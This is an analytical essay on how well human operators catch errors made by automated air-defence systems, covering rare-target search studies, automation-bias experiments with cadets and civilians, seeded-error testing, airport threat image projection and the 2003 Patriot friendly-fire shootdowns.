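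To study still rarer targets, researchers needed far more searches than a few volunteers could do in a laboratory, so they used records from a phone game in which players inspect luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

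*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, reports a close logarithmic relationship between an item's frequency and its detection rate, meaning that the detection rate falls by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a negative detection rate, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often people catch errors that occur once in a million cases.

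Players missed particular rare items while regularly finding others. An overall error base rate can therefore hide how rare the kind of error behind a given accident is. Suppose 2% of a battery's announcements are wrong, and nearly all of these are against drones just outside the permitted zone. The operator may become good at catching these errors and still miss the one announcement in 5,000 that is against an airliner whose transponder has failed. Her overall catch rate would still be high, because nearly all the errors involve drones.

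### When a more accurate machine still does less harm

A better machine leaves fewer errors to catch, so a lower catch rate does not mean that more wrong attacks go ahead. The table applies the measured miss rates to 10,000 pictures or bags. The game rows use the two averages as if they held at exactly 1% and 0.1%, which is only roughly right.

| | Targets in 10,000 | Share missed | Targets missed |
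|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search, 10% prevalence | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| Laboratory search, 1% prevalence | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Phone game, item in 1% of bags | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Phone game, item in 0.1% of bags | 10 | 73% | 7 |

In the laboratory, making targets ten times rarer cut the number missed by about four-fifths. In the game, the same change left the number missed almost unchanged, because the share missed grew about as fast as the number of targets shrank.

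The number of missed errors, *N*·*e*·(1 − *h*), falls if *e* shrinks by a larger factor than the miss rate, 1 − *h*, grows, and rises if *e* shrinks by a smaller factor. For example, if a software update halves *e* from 2% to 1% but the operator's catch rate drops from 90% to 75%, the number of wrong attacks that go ahead rises from 20 to 25 in 10,000. Because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%, a large enough improvement in *e* always reduces the number of wrong attacks. If the miss rate starts at 10%, any improvement of more than tenfold does so even if the operator misses every error.

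The same update would reduce correct vetoes from 180 to 75, so the machine would look much safer in the log even though more wrong attacks went ahead.

### Failing to see the error, or becoming less willing to object

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think rarity raises people's threshold for reporting a target, while others think it reduces their sensitivity, *d′*.

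False alarms help to show whether an observer misses more rare targets because she has raised her threshold for reporting them or because she finds them harder to recognise. Suppose she finds 93% of common targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of empty pictures, which gives a *d′* of about 2.8. When targets become rare, she finds only 70%. If her false alarms also fall, to about 1.3%, her *d′* has not changed and the higher threshold explains all the additional misses. If they stay at 10%, her *d′* has dropped to about 1.8 and she is finding the targets harder to recognise.

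Much of the evidence fits a change of threshold. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that searches for common objects produce many more false positives, as one would expect if observers report common things more readily. The ideal operator described earlier also objects less readily when errors are rare. Some of the low-prevalence effect may therefore be good judgement, provided the observer gives the right weight to the harm of a miss.

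An observer who stops looking after two seconds can also miss a tool in the corner of the picture, even if she would readily have reported it had she seen it. Later experiments suggest that expectations about how likely a target is change both how much evidence people need to report one and how soon they stop looking.

Some misses may occur because an observer who has seen hundreds of empty pictures presses "absent" out of habit before she notices the target. People caught such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer, which led some psychologists to doubt that rarity has much effect on searching.

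*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) reports four experiments that tested these explanations. Observers looked for two kinds of target, one common and one rare. Half of all trials contained a target, so observers didn't fall into the habit of pressing "absent". In some experiments, the pictures appeared in a rapid sequence that observers couldn't end early. Observers still missed the rare targets more often than the common ones. Eye-tracking showed that they sometimes looked straight at a rare target without recognising it, in 12% to 34% of trials depending on the condition.

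This is good evidence that a shifted threshold and early quitting are not the whole explanation, at least when people search for two things at once. Either could still be important in other tasks. An observer who expects butterflies and sees a teddy bear has to recognise something she was barely preparing for, but an operator checking one suspicious track against one transponder record may not face that difficulty.

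The remedy depends on the cause. If the rarity of errors has made operators too reluctant to object, retraining may help. According to the Association for Psychological Science account, results from Wolfe's laboratory suggest that brief retraining might help airport screeners adjust how they search. During a missile attack, though, a crew may not be able to tolerate the extra false vetoes that come with a lower threshold for objecting.

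If operators stop searching too early, more time and fewer competing tasks would help. If they look at the warning sign and don't recognise it, they need practice with the particular kinds of rare error, or a display that makes the contradiction obvious, such as by showing a transponder reply beside the label "missile". A button that cancels the last answer would help with slips of the finger, but less under management by exception, where operators' habitual response is to press nothing.

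### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most direct military comparison began as a public survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to each identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the wing's taper, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden.

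After answering, participants usually received a recommendation that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The survey also described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident about it.

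The rate of switching does not measure how many machine errors people catch, though, because a changed answer can be an improvement. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI went from a wrong answer to a right one in about half of their changes. For those with the most background in AI, the share was nearly 70%.

Participants also had good reason to want advice. In five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, or 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between friend and enemy. Someone performing at that level loses little by following a machine, and may reasonably believe that extensive testing has made it better at the task than they are. Counting every switch to the machine's answer as automation bias would therefore overstate the bias.

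Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture. After statistical adjustment, cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, against 18.2% for the civilians. The confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

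The paper also reports smaller figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians. These are the same mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible.

Kahn and colleagues report that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds. But the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so this would mean that participants rejected it in about nine in ten of the rounds where it was correct. The count therefore appears to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and so agreed with the machine and had no reason to switch. The result is weak evidence that either group distrusted good advice.

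It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but accept that their design can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI did not significantly predict resistance to wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were the 45% of invitees who volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the analysis adjusts for that.

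In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training. The two findings are compatible, because the cadets still followed some wrong advice that they could have checked. An army could reasonably hope to reduce automation bias through education, but not to eliminate it.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life it probably would be, since an operator can learn something about a machine from how it was tested. But in the experiment the label was uninformative, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Operators may therefore defer more to a weapon that has passed demanding trials, even when it errs.

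### How far the results apply to weapon crews

The adjusted 8.3% does not mean that cadets would veto 92% of a weapon's errors. The cadets identified the aircraft before they heard the advice, which gave them an opinion to defend, whereas a missile crew sees the machine's classification first. Cadets who made the same mistake as the machine are not counted among those who switched, but under management by exception their agreement would have let a wrong attack go ahead.

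The cadet study also required every participant to confirm or revise an answer, whereas an operator who does nothing lets the weapon fire. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An operator might therefore let through a doubtful attack that she would have refused to order, a possibility the study could not test.

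The participants and the stakes were also unlike those in a battery. The cadets in Kahn and her colleagues' study spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey in return for 0.1% of the points in a course. A trained crew should recognise aircraft better than students do, and fear of killing friendly pilots may keep it alert. But the crew may also be exhausted, and it has reason to fear that a mistaken veto will let a missile through. It is therefore hard to say whether these differences make laboratory estimates of *h* too high or too low.

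The effect of error frequency is clearer. The aircraft-identification advice was wrong about half the time, and the software in the 2007 targeting experiment was wrong in 20% or 40% of cases. The search experiments suggest that, other things being equal, an operator will catch a smaller share of an air-defence system's errors if it errs in one announcement in a thousand than if it errs at those rates.

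Measuring an operator's catch rate at the real frequency of errors takes a very long experiment. If errors occur once in a thousand announcements, she would have to judge 50,000 announcements to see 50 errors, which would take about 139 hours at ten seconds each. If she caught 25 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 36% to 64%.

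## Planting known errors to measure the catch rate

A trainer can shorten that wait by planting errors. If she mixes 50 false engagement announcements with the real ones, the share that operators veto is a direct estimate of *h*. She already knows that all 50 are wrong, so nobody has to work out afterwards which of 50,000 real engagements were mistaken. Software engineers, who call these planted mistakes seeded errors, were working out the statistics in the 1970s, and many airports use X-ray machines with the method built in.

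### Running a seeded-error test

An air-defence command that wants to know how many wrong engagements its operators would catch first has to choose which errors to plant. Past mistakes, such as when the software mistook a descending airliner for a missile, are the best source because an invented case may contain a giveaway that real errors lack. Each case also needs evidence of the mistake that the operator could find in time, such as a track that began in a civil air corridor. The command can check this by showing the case to an expert, first with no deadline and then with ten seconds. If the expert can't find the error either, an operator's miss is evidence of a poor display and can't be used to judge the operator's attention.

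The software then inserts the cases at times that neither the operator nor her supervisor knows. It spreads them across night shifts and busy afternoons, because tests given only on Tuesday mornings would show only how alert crews are at that time.

A planted announcement must never cause a launch. The operator's screen has to show the usual colour change, tone and countdown, while the launcher receives no order. When the countdown ends, the system removes the false track and records what the operator did.

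A veto before the deadline counts as a catch. The record should also show when the operator reacted, if at all, because an operator who vetoed two seconds too late has a different problem from one who never reacted. The command also has to decide in advance how to score an operator who switches the whole system to standby, since that stops the planted attack but she may have done it for another reason.

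Suppose an operator catches 3 of 20 planted errors. Her estimated catch rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 38%. Suppose a colleague catches 8 of 20. If the two were equally good and caught 11 of the 40 between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time. A commander who sent the first operator for retraining on this evidence could easily be reacting to chance rather than a difference in skill.

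If an operator catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate narrows to about 40% to 60%. Planting 100 errors at one a week takes about two years, and by then the operator may have become better or worse at catching them. The planted errors also need to differ from one another, because repeating the same transponder fault would add little information about how often the operator catches other kinds of error.

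### From planted errors to real ones

Once the command has a catch rate, it can estimate how many real errors got through. H. D. Mills suggested this method for computer programs in internal memoranda, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force. It comes from counting wildlife. A biologist who releases marked fish into a lake and later nets 60% of them can guess that the net also caught about 60% of the unmarked fish.

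Suppose operators veto 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. Over the same period, they veto 12 real engagements that reviewers confirm were wrong. If operators catch real errors as often as planted ones, those 12 are about 60% of all the real errors, so about 20 real engagements were wrong and about 8 of them went ahead.

The Air Force report writes the estimate as

*N* = *s*·*t*/*c*

where *t* is the number of planted errors, *c* is the number of planted errors caught, and *s* is the number of errors caught of either kind. Here *N* is 42 × 50/30, or 70, and subtracting the 50 planted errors leaves 20 real ones. The method is cheap because reviewers need to judge only the vetoed engagements, of which there are few. They don't have to examine the thousands that operators let pass.

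This estimate is rough. Catching 30 of 50 planted errors gives a 95% interval of 45% to 74% for the catch rate, so 12 vetoes could imply anywhere from 16 to 27 real errors, before allowing for chance variation in the number of vetoes. Smaller tests can be close to useless. If operators had caught 3 of 20 planted errors, the same 12 vetoes would imply 80 real errors. One more catch in the test would have lowered the estimate to 60, and one fewer would have raised it to 120.

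If operators catch none of the planted errors, the formula divides by zero. The report's adjusted version, (*s* + 1)(*t* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, always produces a number. With 12 real catches and none of the 20 planted errors caught, it gives 272 errors in total, 252 of them real. A commander should probably read this as a sign that there are many real errors, not as a precise count.

The report also credits M. Hyman with a variant that needs no planted errors. Two programmers search the same program separately, and the overlap between their lists shows how thorough each one was. Two operators could similarly watch the same announcements at separate consoles. If one objects to 12 wrong engagements and the other to 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6, which is again 20. There are no fake cases to recognise and nothing to block. But if some errors are hard for everyone to spot,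 both operators will catch the easy ones, and the estimate will leave out most of the hard ones. The report gives this warning about software bugs, and adds that two people who search in very different ways will overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

### When planted errors are easier to catch

Mills's estimate depends on planted and real errors being equally hard to catch. Suppose operators catch 60% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones. If they veto 12 real errors, there were 60 in total and 48 went ahead. The command, applying the 60% rate, would calculate that only 8 did. If the planted errors were harder to catch than the real ones, the command would instead overestimate how many errors went ahead.

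The mixture of errors can cause trouble even if each planted case is perfectly realistic. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 drones just outside the permitted zone, of which operators caught 22, and 25 airliners, of which they caught 8. The overall rate is still 60%. The estimate now depends on what the 12 real vetoes were:

| Real vetoes | Estimated wrong engagements | Estimated number that went ahead |
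|---|---|---|
| 12, treated as one group | 20 | 8 |
| 11 drones, 1 airliner | 16 | 4 |
| 4 drones, 8 airliners | 30 | 18 |

The Air Force report deals with this by sorting errors into categories of difficulty and making an estimate for each. That helps with the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, but not with unanticipated failures.

The catch rate can depend on the kind of error planted. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper about measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check financial briefs containing planted wrong figures. The model caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a duplicate number in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Lijo cautions that planted errors can overstate detection, citing *Bigger Isn't Always Better* by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026).

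Kumar and colleagues asked five AI models to find bugs in proposed changes to software. They made 100 of the changes by inserting known bugs into templates and took another 50 from real open-source projects. They scored the models from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones, so the first score appears to overstate its performance on real bugs nearly thirteenfold.

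Much of that gap probably has other causes. The artificial changes had a median length of 5 lines and the real ones 117, and scores fell steeply as changes got longer. The answer key for the real bugs is also doubtful, because the researchers generated it automatically from the lines programmers altered while fixing a bug, and some of those alterations may have been tidying. Since the real changes were repairs, a model that found nothing wrong with the new code could also have been right and still scored badly.

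The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real changes for which people had chosen the answers, more than five times its first score on real code but less than half its score on planted bugs. Lijo therefore seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain, and none of these reviewers was human. The finding about length may carry over to weapons, where a planted error is likely to be easier to catch on an otherwise empty screen than among 30 other tracks.

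Lijo intended to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts. A command with an accurate weapon would have the same problem, because it would have few natural errors to compare with its planted ones.

### Threat images in airport X-ray screening

Threat image projection is the fullest working example of error planting. The X-ray machine at an airport checkpoint occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the screen shows her at once whether the machine had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, she or a colleague searches the bag or tests it for explosives.

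Airports typically project images onto 1–4% of bags, partly to measure screeners' performance and partly to keep them used to finding things, because people tend to miss rare targets. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a set hit rate, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 before a score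 has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

A standard formula predicted these figures well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k*·*r*/(1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

The formula also works for shorter tests. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, one with 20 images has a reliability of only about 0.32. If operators differ from one another about as much as screeners do, and an army ranked them on 20 planted errors each, the differences in rank would mostly reflect luck.

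Later tests needed more images because average hit rates had risen to around 90%, leaving little difference between screeners' scores. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognize the images. The airport's machines drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and every object appeared in four images from different angles. Screeners saw an average of 345 projected images every six months. At that rate, a screener would have seen about 2,760 images in four years and many of the objects several times, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

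Some projected images also look fake. Earlier research cited in the paper found that screeners considered about a third of one airport's projected images unrealistic and sometimes recognised a projection as artificial. This concern dates back to at least 2000, when Monichetti and Snyder, in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats.

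Buser and colleagues compared screeners' performance on projected images with their performance in nearly 1,200 more realistic covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected images had roughly 1.5 times the average screener's odds of catching a smuggled item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. However, an earlier study found a modest correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

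Screeners caught a larger share of projected images than of smuggled items. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that a screener who spots 90% of the projections will spot 90% of real threats, but they consider the scores good enough for comparing screeners and tracking changes over time. A command that planted errors could use its results in the same way, to check whether a new display helped or whether the night shift was catching fewer errors, while treating the catch rate itself as probably too high. The covert tests were also staged, so they may not show how often screeners catch a smuggler who has chosen his own method.

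The airport system kept no usable record of false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A screener might therefore get an excellent hit rate by rejecting every second bag. This gap would matter less for a weapon, because a low veto rate in its log already rules out such frequent rejection by capping *f*.

### A test that nobody planned

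A software fault in Pennsylvania accidentally created something close to a seeded-error test. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions on cases where the displayed score was right with those where it was wrong.

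The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag and not investigate. They overrode 34% of all flags, but 43% of the mistaken flags caused by the fault. The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest.

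These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the investigated cases in that band, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The results are encouraging for understated risk but less so for mistaken flags. If overrides count as vetoes, the staff's sensitivity, *d′*, was roughly 0.8 for understated scores but only about 0.2 or 0.3 for mistaken flags. The comparison is loose because staff could also have good reasons to override a correct score. For example, a recent investigation of the same family might make another one unnecessary.

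It is also possible that the staff never noticed anything wrong with the scores. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the correct versions of data that the tool had misread. Someone who formed her own opinion from these would tend to depart from the score when it was wrong, even without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information helped, as did the staff's earlier training in making decisions without a score. They ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Missile crews who have only worked in automatic mode may lack similar experience, and a crew that sees only what the software shows also lacks independent information.

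Like the West Point cadets, the hotline staff had to give an answer in every case. So the study shows that experienced people doing real work can go against a machine when it is wrong, but it can't provide a catch rate for a weapon.

An army could look for accidents of this kind in its own records. If engineers discover that a software version misread one type of transponder for six months, they can go back through the log and count how many of the affected announcements operators vetoed. Those errors were real, so nobody could have recognised them as tests. But the fault may have killed someone before the army learns how often its operators catch such errors.

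### Planting errors in a live weapon

No armed force appears to have publicly described a programme that plants wrong engagements among the real ones a weapon on duty announces and measures how many its operators veto. Such a programme may exist in secret, since a published catch rate would be useful to an enemy. The nearest public example is probably the US Army's use of off-script events when testing Patriot crews, but a crew in a test knows it is being watched. An army might also have serious reasons to hesitate before planting errors in a weapon on duty.

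Planting errors makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Suppose 0.1% of a weapon's real announcements are wrong. The table shows how planting changes the error rate among 10,000 total announcements, and how precise the estimated catch rate is if operators catch half of the planted errors.

| Planted share | Planted errors | Real errors | Share of all announcements that are wrong | 95% interval for the catch rate |
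|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 19% to 81% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 40% to 60% |
| 2.9%, as at the airport | 290 | 10 | 3.0% | 44% to 56% |

The airport's rate would make errors 30 times as common as they are without the test. A rate of 0.1% would disturb the operator much less, but it would still double the number of errors and yield very little information. Pooling results from fifty batteries with 1,000 announcements each would give 50 planted errors a year at that rate, enough to estimate a rough average catch rate across the force. With only one planted error per battery, the test would not identify which crew had stopped checking.

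A mathematical model from Lijo shows how badly planted errors could distort the measured catch rate. In the model, an ideal checker weighs the time spent checking against the harm of a missed error. With Lijo's example values, checking isn't worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of items are wrong, so a checker who faces a real error rate of 0.2% checks nothing and catches nothing. If a trainer plants errors in a further 1% of the items, and the checker minds missing them as much as missing real ones, she will check long enough to catch about 29% of errors. The trainer would then report a 29% catch rate, even though her rate was zero before the test and would return to zero afterward.

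Planting errors can make a crew more vigilant than usual, so the best approach may be to keep planting them permanently. The measured catch rate then applies to the crew's normal working conditions, and the extra vigilance becomes a benefit, as airports intend when they insert images of fake threats into baggage scans. The rate may not apply to kinds of error that the trainer never plants.

Operators will also try to spot the tests. A fixed set of cases can quickly become familiar, as the airport libraries did, and crew members talk to one another. The command can keep writing new cases and compare the catch rates for new and repeated ones. It can also mix recordings of planted and real errors and ask experienced operators to tell them apart. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases contain a giveaway.

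The reverse mistake is more dangerous. An operator who knows about the tests may see a puzzling announcement, assume it is planted, and veto it because vetoing a test does no harm. If the track is a real missile with an unusual flight path, her veto could let it kill people on the ground. Or she may let a supposed test run, trusting the system to block the launch. Buser and colleagues describe a related worry at airports, where screeners who are told that no image was projected may conclude that the bag is safe, when in fact whatever they saw was really in the bag.

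A standing order to treat every announcement as real would help a little. Telling operators the results only at the end of a shift would make it harder for them to learn to recognise the tests. But the command can't leave a false missile on the screen while neighbouring crews react to it, so some immediate feedback is hard to avoid.

The block that is meant to stop a planted attack when operators miss it can also fail. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university teaching notes, poses a problem in which testers plant 100 faults in a program and find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. Mills's method gives an estimate of about 300 real faults, of which 81 remain. The 27 planted faults that nobody found are also still in the program, and the notes repeat a textbook caution about leaving inserted faults behind. In a weapon system, the equivalent is a planted attack that goes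 ahead. Suppose a force plants 10,000 errors a year, its operators miss half, and the block fails once in 10,000 times. The force would then expect to launch an interceptor by mistake about once every two years.

The harm from that launch would depend on how the trainer had built the test. If she had changed the label on a real airliner's track, the interceptor could destroy the airliner. A wholly artificial track in empty sky would be much safer, though debris from the interceptor would still fall. The block can also fail by treating a real missile as a planted one and stopping the defence against it. An army might reasonably conclude that no test of its operators justifies adding such a component to a live battery.

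In a simulator, a trainer can plant hundreds of errors in a week without any chance of a real launch, and can repeat the same raid with different crews. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably catch more errors than they would in the fifth hour of a quiet night shift.

Shadow operation is closer to real duty. One crew controls the weapon while another sits at a second console, which shows the live radar picture and the weapon's announcements but has no connection to a launcher. The trainer plants errors only on the second console. The traffic, boredom and long gaps between errors are the same as on duty, but the shadow crew knows that nothing depends on its decisions and may pay less attention. A shadow console may therefore give too low a catch rate, while a simulator is likely to give one that is too high. If both gave about 60% for the same set of errors,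 the figure would be hard to dismiss. If the simulator gave 80% and the shadow console 20%, the command would know that its crews can recognise the errors when they look, but would still have to find out how often they look on duty.

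## What the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about a clean record

Operators face real errors in combat, and investigators study an error closely when it kills friendly aircrew. The US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They had shot down none in the 1991 Gulf War, and between the two wars the Army came to trust the system's automatic mode.

### No friendly losses in 1991

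When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where software could more easily mistake one object for another. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the studies that supported the restriction. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, so in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles.

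In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, when automatic mode misidentified tracks, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft. He thinks self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

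The 1991 record was weak evidence for that trust. According to UPI (2003), Patriot batteries were on "weapons hold" during the war, so they could fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. This ruled out most situations in which a battery might attack a friendly aircraft, however the software classified it. The record was also short. The Pentagon at first claimed that Patriots had hit 41 of the 42 Scuds they targeted. If those were all the engagements, finding no friendly aircraft among the 42 targets is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate of up to about 7% of engagements being against friendly aircraft.

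Exercises gave a better idea of the risk, because the organisers knew which aircraft were friendly. In a 1988 exercise with jammed radios and transponders, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones, compared with 6% when transponders were working. A 1993 exercise with aircraft and missile batteries in the same airspace produced what the National Research Council called unacceptably high levels of simulated friendly losses. So the Army had evidence from before and after the war that the clean record might not last under looser rules.

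### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile struck it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at them, and the aircraft had not answered the system's radio query.

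The software identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, drawn from many kinds around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

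The crew's one useful option was to wait. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to engage early and trust the system, and delay looks reckless to people who believe a missile is coming at them. UPI describes a simulation from the 1990s in which waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of friendly losses by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through. However, the simulated enemies were aircraft, and a crew with only one minute to stop a missile can't wait that long.

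This may not have been a missing veto in the strict sense. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they ordered the attack and could have prevented it by doing nothing. The ministry also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it means working apart from its headquarters. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

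### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no interceptor would launch until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before an attack. In effect, they had replaced management by exception with management by consent. But the order to ready a launcher, which now served as consent to fire, was also the order a cautious officer would give to prepare for a possible attack.

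On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, reported a ballistic missile. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the battalion's command centre also took the track for a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front did the same and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

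The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley is sure the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired. The missiles hit White's aircraft and killed him.

The Washington Post's article describes the command centre as ordering the launch, which makes the decision sound deliberate. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's unofficial rewrite of a news report, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre violated proper procedures by ordering the battery to "launch status". If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's account better than the Post's.

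The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when several Patriot radars operated near one another and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. If that happened here, the additional radars helped cause the error they appeared to confirm.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the best public description of the crew's screen. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war and relied on unnamed sources for the shootdown. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the track looked unlike any false track the crew had seen. The operators could have pressed a tab to find out whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile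 or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen then showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile. According to Riggs's sources, this battery received orders to launch, but its officers had more time and held fire while they examined the flight data. The second aircraft returned safely. The next day, the battery near Karbala saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft too.

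### Two aircraft out of what?

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory called this 18% error rate unacceptable. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 52%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The battery did not launch a missile.

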